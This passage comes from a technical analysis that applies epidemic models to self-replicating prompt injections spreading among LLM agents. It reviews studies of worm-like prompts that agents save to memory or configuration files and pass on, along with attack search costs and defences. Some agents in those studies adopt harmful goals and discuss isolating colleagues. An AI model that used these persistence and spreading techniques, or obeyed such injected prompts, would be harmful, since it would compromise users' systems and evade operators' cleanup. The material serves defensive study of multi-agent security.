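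A cumulative limit fails much sooner. Once the number infected has settled at 10, one agent per hour is infected from outside and four are infected by other agents. An attacker who steals a key from each newly infected agent has more than 33 keys within seven hours. In a large population, keeping R0 below 1 can delay this but cannot prevent it, because a lower R0 only reduces the number of further infections that each outside infection causes. The operator also has to stop the outside infections or revoke the stolen keys.

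Steady seeding also changes what an R0 below 1 guarantees as the population grows. If every agent reads the web, a population ten times larger probably picks up ten times as many seeds. The number infected then grows in proportion to the population and eventually exceeds any fixed f, while the infected share stays constant. If each agent picks up the prompt from outside once every 100 hours on average, the simple formula gives 10% infected in the example. The full SIS equation gives 7%, because some seeds and contacts reach agents that are already infected.

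A fixed share can fail in the same way if seeding is heavy enough. At R0 = 0.8, with the same rates, one third of the population would be infected if each agent picked up the prompt from outside about once every eight and a half hours. Agents recover faster than they infect each other, but nearly half of all new infections come from outside, and R0 doesn't include those.

### How long the bound lasts

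A fault bound that will fail eventually may still hold for long enough. If R0 is above 1 and I0 agents are infected at the start, the number infected early on is I0 × exp((β − γ)t). Setting this equal to f and solving for t gives the time to breach:

t ≈ ln(f/I0)/(β − γ)

With β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per hour, one agent infected at the start and a limit of 33, the time to reach the limit is ln(33)/0.2, or about 17 hours. The SIS equation gives 23 hours, because growth slows as more contacts are with agents that are already infected. The formula therefore slightly underestimates the time for a group of 100, which is a safe error for an operator. It applies only if the infection eventually exceeds the limit. If R0 is between 1 and 1.5, a one-third bound on current infections holds on average, however long the infection lasts.

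Making the population larger delays the breach only a little. If f is one third of n, a population ten times larger has a limit ten times higher. The infection doubles every three and a half hours and needs 3.3 more doublings to reach the higher limit, so each tenfold increase in the population adds about 11.5 hours. By the SIS equation, an infection that takes 23 hours to breach the limit among 100 agents takes about 69 hours among a million. Britton and Pardoux show that, in general, the time a large outbreak needs to take off grows with the logarithm of the population. An attacker who starts with ten seeds instead of one brings the breach forward by 11.5 hours.

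Even this small delay disappears on a shared forum, because the transmission rate there rises with the number of readers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines StockAgent, a simulated trading system in which every agent reads every post. The bound would therefore fail sooner there in a large population than in a small one.

The time to breach also varies from one outbreak to another. Kobayashi simulated twelve epidemics with identical rates and found very large differences between them, with more falling below the curve predicted by the average than above it. A few fast outbreaks raise the average. Those are the ones that matter to an operator, who should therefore not count on having the average time before a breach.

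Whether 17 or 23 hours is enough depends on the task. Four agents that approve a payment in ten minutes need the bound to hold only for those ten minutes, if they start uninfected and keep nothing from earlier infections. A group that maintains a shared ledger for months needs the bound to hold the whole time.

### The corrected claim

The original claim treats all these cases as one. The condition for the bound to hold is different for each meaning of "bounded":

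- **A fixed number of faulty agents in a growing population.** R0 must not exceed 1, and the number of seeds must not grow with the population. Even then the bound holds only with a certain probability, which is much higher when R0 is well below 1.
- **A fixed share of agents at any one moment.** Recovery need not outpace transmission. For a limit of one third, R0 can be as high as 1.5 if cleaned agents can catch the infection again, and about 3.28 if they become immune. Small groups need a margin below these values, and so do groups that face large or repeated seeding.
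- **A fixed share of agents over the whole period.** With immunity and a tiny initial seed, R0 can be at most 1.22 for a limit of one third. Without immunity it must not exceed 1 if the period is long. In both cases the seeding has to stop, or the operator has to undo the lasting effects of old infections.
- **Any limit for a short time.** R0 can take any value, as long as the initial infection is below the limit and the task ends before the infection reaches it.

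## Infection curves measured in simulated agent populations

The limits on R0 depend on how agents catch an infection and how they lose it. Researchers have observed both in simulated populations of language-model agents, and in most of these populations the infection reached nearly every agent. In the best-documented experiment, the SIS equation greatly underestimates how many agents stay infected, probably because agents received new copies of the infection before losing the old one. A one-third fault bound therefore fails at a much lower R0 than the 1.5 that the equation predicts.

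### An image passed between pairs of agents

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ran the first large experiment, which used images and simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. Every agent ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that takes in images as well as text. Each had a role, a record of its last three chats and an album that held up to ten images. In every round, half the agents picked an image from their album and sent it with a question to their partner. The partner replied and added the image to its own album, which dropped its oldest image if it was full.

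The attacker's image looked ordinary, but the researchers had altered it so that an agent would tend to pick it over the others in its album and then produce a preset harmful sentence. Infection could pass only from questioner to answerer. The researchers counted an agent as currently infected if it produced that exact sentence in the current round.

In a population of 256 agents, one agent started with the image. When chats were short and similar to each other, about 14% of agents were currently infected at round 8, 91% at round 16 and 99% at round 24. Longer and more varied chats slowed the spread a little, with between 81% and 87% infected at round 16. A group of 256 can tolerate at most 85 Byzantine faults, and the number of infected agents passed that limit between rounds 8 and 16.

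These runs show little about how much outbreaks vary by chance. In the short chats, the cumulative share of infected agents at rounds 8, 16 and 24 matched to two decimal places across four versions of the image. The runs probably used the same random pairings, and the image must have spread at almost every opportunity.

### The equation behind the curve

Gu and colleagues derive an equation for the share of agents that carry the image, c. They write β for the chance that one chat passes the image from a carrier to a non-carrier. That is the infection chance per contact, p, in the terms used so far. The derivation has three steps:

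- With N agents there are N/2 chats per round. A chat creates a new carrier if the questioner carries the image, the answerer does not, and the image passes. The chance of all three is c × (1 − c) × p.
- New carriers per round, as a share of the population, are therefore pc(1 − c)/2.
- Each carrier loses the image with a constant chance γ per round, which removes a share γc.

Together these give:

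dc/dt = pc(1 − c)/2 − γc

This is the SIS equation with a transmission rate of p/2, because an agent asks questions in only half of the rounds. R0 is p/(2γ) and the endemic level is 1 − 2γ/p. The paper's condition for a provably safe population, p ≤ 2γ (written there as β ≤ 2γ), is the standard threshold R0 ≤ 1. If the equation is right about the endemic level, a group that tolerates one third of its members being faulty would need only p ≤ 3γ.

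The condition guarantees that the infection eventually disappears, but this may take many rounds. When p = 2γ = 0.8, an infection that starts in half of the agents takes 45 rounds to fall to 5%.

Gu and colleagues also show that the equation matches a simulation of 16,384 agents, but the simulation contained no language models. It drew random numbers using the equation's infection and recovery probabilities, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether real agents recover at a constant rate.

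### A million agents and 1,024 seeds

The paper is best known for a run with about a million agents. To save computing time, the researchers placed the image in 1,024 agents in this run, although the abstract and opening figure describe placing it in a single agent. The 32 rounds still took nearly a month on eight graphics processors. Current infection reached 96% at round 22.

The infection could not be expected to spread faster than that. Applying the equation one round at a time from 1,024 seeds also gives 96% at round 22 if every chat with an infected questioner passes the image on and no agent loses it.

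A single seed would have needed about 17 more rounds than the 1,024 seeds did. Only questioners infect others, so the number of infected agents can grow by at most half per round on average. Starting from one agent, that gives fewer than 300,000 infected after 31 rounds, by which time nearly all of the million are infected according to the caption of the opening figure. The main claim still holds, because the time needed to infect the population grows only with the logarithm of its size. Gu and colleagues calculate that a billion agents would take about 14 rounds longer than a million. Their formula treats growth as continuous, and counting in whole rounds gives 17.

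### Carriers without symptoms

Some attacks failed when the researchers made only very small changes to the image. Infection rose very slowly in one case, fell suddenly in another, and stayed low throughout in a third. In all three, infected questioners kept picking the image and passing it along at a high rate, but the share of agents carrying the image that produced the harmful sentence fell.

Part of this drop occurs because Gu and colleagues counted only exact matches as infections, and many agents swapped a word in the sentence or added a few of their own. When the researchers recounted with a looser measure of similarity, they concluded that their main results understate the attack.

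The failed cases matter more for fault bounds than they did for the attack, because an agent that carries the image counts as faulty even if it produces no harmful output. An operator who counts only harmful outputs could see a low and falling number while the image spreads through the whole population.

### Forgetting and catching it again

The equation assumes that a carrier is equally likely to lose the image in every round, but an album keeps the image until newer ones push it out. With ten places this takes about 20 rounds, so forgetting had little effect on the main runs. The researchers also tried albums with only two places, which were a stronger test of the assumption.

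An agent receives an image only when it answers, which happens every second round on average. Two new images therefore take about four rounds to arrive, so γ is about 1/4. With p close to 1, R0 is 2 and the infection should level off at 50%. The measured level was between 44% and 56% at round 16, but it kept rising and reached 90% at about round 23.

Re-exposure can explain this. Each time an agent answers an infected questioner, it stores the image again as the newest in its album, so the forgetting starts over. Once most questioners are infected, most of the images an agent receives are new copies of that image.

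The effect is easy to calculate. An agent with a two-image album is a carrier if at least one of the last two images it received was a copy. Each image it receives is a copy with probability pc, so the chance that neither was is (1 − pc)². When the infection is steady:

c = 1 − (1 − pc)²

Apart from c = 0, the solution is c = (2p − 1)/p². The table compares it with the SIS endemic level for the same infection chance.

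| Infection chance per chat (p) | R0 | Endemic level with constant γ | Endemic level with re-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 33% | 89% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 100% |

Both calculations put the threshold at R0 = 1, since an agent seldom receives a second copy while the infection is rare. Their results soon diverge above the threshold. At R0 = 1.5, the infection stays within one third of the agents under the SIS equation but reaches 89% with re-exposure. With re-exposure, it stays within one third only if R0 is at most 1.10.

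Longer albums raise this limit slightly, but never above 1.22, which is also the limit for the total ever infected in the SIR model. The limits match because the equation for the steady level approaches the SIR final-size equation as the album grows. An agent with a long album counts as infected if any of its many recent contacts infected it, much as an agent in an SIR outbreak counts if any contact ever did.

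Gu and colleagues did not test re-exposure separately, for example by stopping agents from storing a second copy. Still, the calculation comes close to the measured timing. With p = 1 and one seed among 256 agents, it predicts 90% infection at about round 25.

The same problem probably affects any agent whose newer notes or messages displace older ones. It doesn't arise when an operator wipes agents at random times, because a wipe removes every copy at once, however recently the last one arrived. A constant γ is reasonable in that case. The one-third bound may therefore allow an R0 of 1.5 if agents recover by being wiped, but only about 1.1 if they recover by forgetting.

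### Text that spread through simulated towns

Gu and colleagues also planted a written prompt in one agent's chat history, but it infected no other agents. Later the same year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed text spreading among agents running on GPT-4o, a more capable model. Lee and Tiwari simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs, with four exchanges of dialogue per meeting. Each outbreak began with one agent whose instructions the researchers had overwritten, so the experiment measures how the prompt spreads but not how hard the first infection is.

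The number of infected agents followed an S-shaped logistic curve until every agent in the town was infected. This took 4.7 turns with 10 agents, 6.3 with 20, about 7 with 30, about 10 with 40 and about 11 with 50. The number of turns per agent therefore fell from 0.47 to 0.21, which Lee and Tiwari describe as more efficient spread in larger towns, although any infection that multiplies would show this pattern.

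An SIS infection also grows along a logistic curve, so the shape alone doesn't show whether agents recover. The final level is more informative, because full infection means that agents hardly ever lost the prompt.

Agents kept the prompt because of how their memory worked. Before speaking, an agent recalled the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and GPT-4o rated the importance from 1 to 10. The prompt contained wording that raised its importance rating from about 2 to 10. When the researchers removed that wording, agents forgot the prompt sooner, and the infection died out after about three turns instead of reaching the whole population, whatever the size of the town.

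A constant recovery rate would also be a poor description here. Agents recall three memories at a time, so a low-rated prompt probably stays in use only until an agent has three better-rated memories. Since all the agents began with similarly short memories, they would have stopped using the prompt at about the same time.

### Alarm that peaked and then settled

Unlike the previous two experiments, the July 2026 evacuation simulation in *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* produced a stable infection in only part of the population. Alarm spread among the agents instead of a prompt. In each of 20 three-minute runs, 24 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fled a building and then waited in a safe area. One agent in each run was panicked from the start.

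On average, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at 22%. Neither SIS nor SIR with fixed rates can reproduce both the peak and the plateau, because SIS cannot overshoot its plateau and SIR cannot settle at a nonzero level. The best SIR fit had a recovery rate close to zero, which kept alarm from dying out but raised R0 to a meaningless 5.0. Its typical error was 0.128, well above that of the SIS fit.

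The most likely reason is that the rates changed during the run. Frightened agents crowding towards an exit see more alarm around them, and have more reason to be alarmed, than agents safely outside. This makes an R0 estimated from the calm phase misleading for a fault bound. A plateau of 22% corresponds to an R0 of about 1.3, and fitting SIS to each run separately gave a median of 1.4. Both are below 1.5, the SIS limit for a one-third bound, yet the average alarmed share passed one third within the first 20 seconds. Individual runs also differed widely, with alarmed shares late in the run ranging from 0% to 76%.

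The paper's results did support one assumption of the standard models, that each contact acts independently. If agents instead needed several alarmed neighbours to convince them, alarm would spread disproportionately faster once many agents were alarmed. The paper tested for this and found no sign of it.

It is less safe to assume that agents mix well. In another test, 26 agents stood in a lane 80 metres long, with four panicked agents at one end. Nearly all the agents within 12 metres became alarmed, but only 15% of those in the farthest stretch did. The lane had no barriers, but agents reacted only to others close by, which was enough to keep most of the alarm near its source.

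### Newer models and shared documents

Later studies often kept the Agent Smith design, mostly to test defences that raise the recovery rate. *Cowpox* (2025) used the same albums and chat histories for 64 rounds. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) ran 128 agents with four seeds, still mainly on LLaVA-1.5, but also ran tests on InternVL2, Qwen2-VL and InstructBLIP, three other small image models.

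The curves were measured on old models, which limits what they can show. LLaVA-1.5 is small, and building the adversarial image required full access to its internal workings, which an attacker does not have for closed commercial models. In most runs all agents also used the same model, which favours the attacker. Mixing models gives only partial protection, because an image built against both LLaVA and InstructBLIP infected nearly all agents in a population split evenly between them. The infection chance near 1 therefore can't be assumed for current agents. However, the effects of population size, re-exposure and the number of initially infected agents follow from how agents meet and remember, so they should apply to newer models too.

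The best population data on newer models come from *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026), which measured its infection curves rather than projecting them as *AgentWorm* did. Its agents are personal assistants that read and write documents for their users. The assistants never exchange messages, but the users share the documents. An infected assistant keeps the attacker's instructions in its memory and copies them into documents it writes later, with help from an outside server that the attacker runs. Blocking access to unknown servers would remove that help.

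The largest runs had 30 assistants and three infected documents at the start, with three different workplaces or social circles for each of four models:

| Model | Agents infected by the end | Infections caused by each early-infected agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 |

A group of 30 agents can tolerate at most nine Byzantine faults, or 30% of the group. By step 20 of about 55, the average infected share was already above that bound for three of the four models, at 36–43%. It was 28% for GPT-5.6 Luna, whose runs exceeded the bound later.

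The right-hand column is not the ratio of transmission to recovery, though it resembles R0. In the paper's smaller test populations, infected assistants kept the instructions with no measurable loss for as long as the researchers tracked the assistants, up to 15 steps. With recovery near zero, an agent goes on infecting others until the run ends or no uninfected agents are left, so each agent might have infected more in a larger population or a longer run. One agent that infected 19 others also greatly raised the Kimi-K2.6 average, which would be about 1.4 without it.

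The number of infected agents grew almost linearly, by about one every two steps, whereas the standard models predict exponential growth at first. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to uninfected assistants rarely encountering infected documents. The formula for the time to breach would be unreliable for such a population.

Transmission was also very uneven. Just over half of the infected agents infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of all infections. The top three spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run. For the same average number of infections per agent, this unevenness makes an outbreak from a single seed more likely to fail. An outbreak can also accelerate suddenly if it reaches a widely read agent.

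Documents can also infect agents, and neither SIS nor SIR includes a source of infection outside the agents. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document written at step 5 infected 14 agents directly over the next 41 steps. In another run, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its documents were still in circulation. The number of infected agents therefore doesn't fully measure the danger, since a population with none could still have a new outbreak.

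Working attacks cost more to find against more resistant models. The researchers needed 109 trial runs, costing under $2 in model use, to find an attack that spread reliably among GPT-OSS-120B agents. For GPT-5.6 Luna, they needed 4,002 runs and about $199. They stopped the search on Grok 4.6, the strongest model in the study, after 571 runs to save money. By then, about one attempt in five was spreading from the first infected agent to a second. The success rate against Luna had been about half that after a similar number of runs, so the early stop is weak evidence that Grok 4.6 would have resisted a longer search.

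## Infection chances measured one contact at a time, and what is projected from them

Running a whole population of agents is slow and expensive, so most newer studies test one contact at a time. Researchers put an infected agent in touch with an uninfected one, repeat this many times and count how often the infection passes, which gives them the infection chance, p. To calculate the reproduction number, R0, they also need the number of agents that an infected agent reaches, k, and the time until it recovers. They usually choose both values themselves, so the resulting R0 is only partly measured.

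The same p can put a group on either side of the threshold, depending on k, the number of links its operator gives each agent. In a small experiment reported in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave groups of six grok-4.3 agents 36 two-choice tasks set in fictional situations, with one agent in each group asserting a wrong answer. The wrong answer passed directly to 0.67 agents on average when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In all three cases, one third of neighbours adopted it.

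But extra links don't always raise R0. Niu and colleagues prove that if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its recipients, the threshold doesn't depend on how many recipients there are. Doubling the number of contacts then halves the chance of infection at each one. A researcher who measures p in long conversations and multiplies it by a large k assumes that an infected agent has time for that many of them.

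### An infection chance per target

*AgentWorm* reports 2,250 trials on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents that can use a computer's files, commands and messaging accounts. In each trial, an infected agent tried to infect a clean one. The trials covered five language models, three routes (a web page, an add-on package and a direct message) and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the attacker's instructions in its own configuration, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the instructions on. This happened in 63% of trials.

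| Model | All three conditions, first attempt | All three conditions, up to three attempts | Passed the prompt on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

In each contact in these trials, the infected agent could make up to three attempts on the same target, each with up to eight turns of conversation, so p here is the chance of infection per target, not per message.

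Repeated attempts on one target were also not independent. If each attempt on GLM-5 had an independent 48% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate was 56%. This is partly because the average combines easy and hard routes. Add-on packages succeeded against GLM-5 in 90% of trials and each of the other two routes in 39%, and a target that resists a route once will probably resist it again. The standard models treat every contact as independent, so they overstate the spread when the same agents meet repeatedly.

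The last column is the most useful for an epidemic model, because an agent that saves the prompt and passes it on spreads the infection whether or not it also does the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 often saved the attacker's instructions but refused to run the harmful command, so it passed the prompt on more often than it met all three conditions.

Some defences widen this gap. Blocking the commands that the harmful tasks needed cut their success rate to zero, but 70% of targets still passed the prompt on, compared with 76% without the block. Running the agent's tools in a sealed container stopped the spread, because changes to the agent's configuration disappeared at the end of each session.

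The infection chance can also change as a prompt travels. In a further test of up to five successive hops, infections lasted an average of 4.8 hops through add-on packages, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Packages and web pages deliver the same text every time, but in direct messages each agent had to write the prompt out again, and an order from a coordinator gradually turned into a suggestion from a peer. The infection chance per hop for direct messages was 74%, compared with 99% in single-contact trials of direct messages with Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model.

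### From one target to 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* multiplies its success rates by an assumed k of five, which it calls conservative, to get between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent in each cycle of interaction. Starting from one infected agent among 40,000, the paper's SIS equations imply that infections exceed a one-third fault bound after about six cycles on Minimax-M2.5 and nine or ten on Kimi-K2.5. Halving the infection chance delays the breach by only three or four cycles because the infection grows exponentially in both cases.

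The experiment provides no evidence that k is five. An infected agent that made every permitted attempt on five targets could need 120 turns of conversation per cycle. If it had time for only one attempt on each target, the first-attempt rates would give 1.1 to 3.1 new infections per cycle. Counting every target that passed the prompt on within three attempts would give 2.8 to 4.8.

Whether the fault bound holds can depend entirely on k. Suppose that p is 63% and operators clean half of the infected agents in each cycle, the faster of the two cleanup rates in the paper. The same equations then give these results:

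| Contacts per cycle (k) | Endemic level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 5 | 51% |

The same measured infection chance is therefore compatible with no lasting outbreak, an outbreak that stays within a one-third bound, or one that exceeds it. *AgentWorm* also gives reasons to expect slower spread outside the laboratory. Other messages would compete for an agent's attention, people might notice odd requests, and some operators change the default settings.

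*Share-Borne AI Virus* did not have to assume a value for k, because contacts arose from simulated office work and social life. Assistants that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But depending on the model, only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, partly because infected assistants did not copy the goal into everything they wrote.

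Those assistants also had fewer contacts than *AgentWorm* assumes. In the smaller test groups, which ran for 10 to 20 steps, an assistant received on average 1.2 documents from others in the quietest groups and 4.6 in the busiest. Steps and cycles differ, but 4.6 documents in a whole run is far fewer than five long conversations per cycle. The busier groups did not have noticeably wider outbreaks, perhaps because they also had more members to reach.

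### Ideas that spread through a team

Agents can also pass on a belief or goal by persuading each other in ordinary messages. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this in a small coding team and in a chain of brief meetings. A language model revised the prompts over several generations, and the researchers kept those that spread best, so the infection chances are higher than they would be for a typical first attempt.

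The coding team had six agents that shared files, took tasks from a queue and sent each other private messages. One of them, the seed, could only send messages. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end of the run. Harmless ideas, such as a concern for whales, generally spread better than harmful ones, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans.

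In one arrangement the seed could message all five colleagues. In the other it could message only one, who could message the rest, and adoption was much lower because the idea often failed to spread beyond that first colleague. A seed that infects five colleagues is therefore not enough to show an R0 of 5. If those five infect nobody, the outbreak ends there, even in a much larger population.

Gemini 3 Flash agents that had adopted a harmful idea also often discussed converting or isolating colleagues that had not. In a group that decides by vote, such agents could block or distort a decision before doing any other damage.

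### A chain of agents with wiped memories

The chain tested whether a prompt could persist without constant reinforcement. In each session, an infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act or send messages. The researchers then wiped both agents' conversations, leaving only their files. If the initially clean agent's files now contained the prompt and were likely to make that agent spread it, the agent met a new clean one in the next session.

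One file mattered more than the others. Its contents went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any messages, and the agent could edit it. In tests with prompts that asked agents to carry out a specific action, the results depended on where the spreader carried the infection:

| Where the spreader carried the prompt | Infected the target | Spreader failed to pass it on | Target did not adopt it |
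|---|---|---|---|
| First spreader, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| File loaded into the system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The figure for other files is low mostly because agents overlooked or dismissed the prompt when they started a new session. When they passed it on, they infected about 55% of their targets, compared with 71% for agents that carried it in their system prompt. Many of the agents in the bottom row had in effect recovered when the researchers wiped their conversations, although the prompt was still on disk.

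Papadopoulos and colleagues' rough rule for these results is that an infection tends to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per contact. This is the usual threshold of R0 = 1. In the chain, 88% of later infections were in the system-prompt file, so the average infection chance was about 50%, and two contacts per infected agent would reach the threshold. At 17%, it would take six.

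The rule doesn't account for time. An agent can easily make two contacts before recovery in a busy network, but may never do so if an operator resets every agent each night. The chain also made spreading easier by automatically connecting agents that had little else to do. Agents with coding tasks often failed to pass the prompt on, and in a simulated copy of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, posts alone never spread a prompt beyond the first agent it infected.

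### The same model can resist one prompt and spread another

Susceptibility varied widely among models in the chain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers wrote the prompt into its system-prompt file, it deleted the prompt and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its file contained no other instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general ability was a poor predictor of resistance.

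Results from one setting didn't carry over to the other. In the coding team, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both resisted the belief in AI dominance, but in the chain both spread prompts to take specific actions, some of them damaging. An infection chance is therefore specific to a model, prompt and setting. Using one value for a whole population assumes that all its agents are alike in these respects.

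### Warnings, and agents that clean each other

Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning to some agents' standing instructions. It said that some ideas spread from agent to agent, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of such an idea. This stopped the action prompts almost completely. The researchers then tried to get around the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, testing more than 150 new prompts over 15 generations, and none spread beyond one hop.

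Written instructions helped far less in *AgentWorm*. The strongest version told agents not to change their own configuration in response to instructions in a message, web page or add-on package. It lowered the success rate from 65% to 37% across four models, which raises the threshold from about 1.5 contacts to 2.7. The attacker's instructions ended up in the same file as the defensive ones, and models often followed whichever were more specific. The warning in the chain may have worked better because it targeted self-copying, which is hard to hide in a prompt that spreads through messages.

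Some warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the prompt from its instructions. The SIR and SIS models have no such process, because γ in those models doesn't depend on whom an infected agent meets. It is easy to add. Let v be the share of agents that have the warning and are immune, and c the chance that a meeting with one of them cleans an infected agent. While infection is rare and nothing else cleans agents, each infected agent causes kp(1 − v) new infections per hour and recovers at the rate kvc. The infection shrinks if:

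kvc > kp(1 − v), which is the same as v > p/(p + c)

The number of contacts, k, cancels out because an infected agent with more contacts meets more agents it can infect but also more that can cure it. If p is 50% and c is 25% (a figure invented for illustration), warning just over two thirds of the agents is enough at any k. Without such cures, if agents never recovered in any other way, the infection could persist unless every agent had the warning.

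### A prompt that changes as it spreads

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed prompts about ideologies over ten hops and found that some kept infecting agents at much the same rate after most of the original belief had disappeared. One message about American dominance became a concern for the technical system the agents ran on, as they retold it in their own words and blended it with their existing instructions. An operator who looks for the original belief would miss these later infections, which still count towards a fault bound.

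Changes can also make a prompt spread better. In runs of 20 hops, all four action prompts survived, two mostly as exact copies and two with larger changes. When the researchers tested the surviving versions of the latter two in 50 new meetings each, some infected more agents than the original had. But rewording weakened the prompt in *AgentWorm*'s direct messages. The infection chance can therefore rise or fall as a prompt changes, and a projection that fixes it at its first-hop value may be wrong after several generations.

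### Acting on inherited work and passing it on

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, harm rose from 0–5% on normal tasks to 40–95% after an unsafe handoff. The experiment used RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 tests covering jobs such as releasing software, paying suppliers and handling medical data. A version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened safeguards began each job and stopped just before completing a prohibited action. The agent under test then received this history as if it were the preceding work, with an instruction to continue. The experiment counted harm only if a protected log recorded the agent under test carrying out the prohibited action.

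The history, which presented a harmful result as unfinished work, was often more effective than a direct request for the same result. The rate rose from 40% with a direct request to 85% with the history for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 20% to 55% for GLM-5.3. Qwen3.8-27B already obeyed 90% of direct requests, so its rate rose only to 95%.

These figures measure adoption, not how often one agent would infect another, because the researchers delivered the unsafe history themselves and each test ended with the second agent. The harm rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the infection chance, p. It overstates p if an agent does the harmful task but never mentions it to another agent, and understates p if an agent refuses the task but passes the history on, as Kimi-K2.5 did with some prompts in *AgentWorm*.

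Absence of harm doesn't measure recovery either. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received only part of the unsafe history, it did no harm in 60 tests, but it also never completed the safe alternative that the test provided. Of those tests, 22 ran out of time and the other 38 ended without a resolution.

The sample is also small, with one run per scenario and condition. Wu and colleagues point out that a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The GLM-5.3 variant with the lowest harm rate after a handoff had a rate of 8 out of 20, which gives a standard 95% interval of 19% to 64%. Even if every agent that acted also passed the work on, that interval would put the threshold anywhere between about 1.6 and 5.2 handoffs.

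### How many contacts would cross the threshold

For a known recovery time, the threshold value of k is 1 divided by the product of that time and p. The table uses the five-hour average from the earlier example. If agents recovered in half an hour instead, every value in the last column would be ten times higher. If agents recover by being wiped, a limit of one third on the share currently infected allows 50% more contacts than the table shows.

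Most of the values are below one contact per hour, so modest communication is enough for an infection to spread among susceptible models unless recovery is fast.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they set or assumed | Contacts per hour at which R0 passes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentWorm* | 40–84% success per target, by model | Five contacts per cycle; 5% or 50% of infected agents cleaned per cycle | 0.24–0.50 |
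| Papadopoulos and colleagues, system-prompt file | 55% infection per meeting | One partner per session; no recovery time | 0.36 |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, other files | 17% infection per meeting | One partner per session; no recovery time | 1.2 |
| Niu and colleagues | 33% adoption of a false claim per neighbour | Two, four or five links per agent | 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | 40–95% harmful action after one handoff | Delivery of the unsafe history; no onward contacts or recovery time | 0.21–0.50, if every agent that acts also passes the work on |
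| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | 69–100% adoption per infected document read | Simulated workflows that determine who reads what | 0.20–0.29, counting only infected documents that clean assistants read |

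## Recovery: what cleans an agent and how fast it must happen

Most experiments on the probability of infection either assumed a recovery time or left it out. An agent that saves the infecting prompt to a file usually stays infected until somebody deletes the prompt, because it survives a restart. Cleanup can still keep the number of faulty agents within the bound or end an outbreak, but only if it reaches most infected agents before they have had much time to infect others.

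### Five ways to recover

An agent has recovered when it no longer carries the prompt in a form it can pass on, so an agent that has only stopped doing harm is still infected. Recovery has five main causes, and after most of them the agent can be reinfected by the same prompt.

| Cause | What removes the prompt | Can the agent catch it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Newer material pushes it out of memory | Yes |
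| Session reset | The conversation ends and its text disappears | Yes |
| Operator cleanup | A person or program deletes it from files and memory | Yes, unless the operator also blocks it |
| Self-correction | The agent recognises the prompt and deletes it | Probably not, as long as it still recognises the prompt |
| Correction by a peer | Another agent talks it into deleting the prompt, or sends it something that displaces the prompt | Yes, unless it keeps a warning or the cure |

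Forgetting is the least dependable way to clean an agent. It worked in Agent Smith because the albums automatically discarded their oldest image. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested agents with text memories that cut off old text, summarised it or ranked it by relevance, and found that none of these methods reliably removed malicious instructions. A summary can retain an instruction, and a relevance ranking can keep retrieving it.

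Telling an agent to stop may not work either. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes a case where a user corrects an agent that has stored a harmful preference, but the preference stays in long-term memory. The agent relapses when a later task retrieves that memory. In the SIS model, such an agent counts as still infected after the correction.

Correction by a peer can give an agent lasting protection. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, some of the agents cured by peers that had been warned wrote themselves a note to distrust instructions in their own files.

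Operators also have to clean the agents infected later, not just those where the outbreak began. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for groups in which a few attacking agents mislead the others. One dealt only with the attackers, and the other also dealt with the agents they had misled. After three rounds of discussion, attacks through poisoned memory succeeded 11% more often under the first defence, and attacks through tools 30% more often, because the misled agents kept spreading the false content without the attackers. These agents were not carrying a self-replicating prompt, but with such a prompt too, removing the first infected agents doesn't end an outbreak that has already spread to others.

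### Why a restart may change nothing

A language model remembers nothing between sessions, so anything an agent recalls from an earlier session comes from files or a database that its software loads. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) points out that without such storage, an injected instruction usually lasts only as long as the session. An agent that has storage may save the instruction and read it again later.

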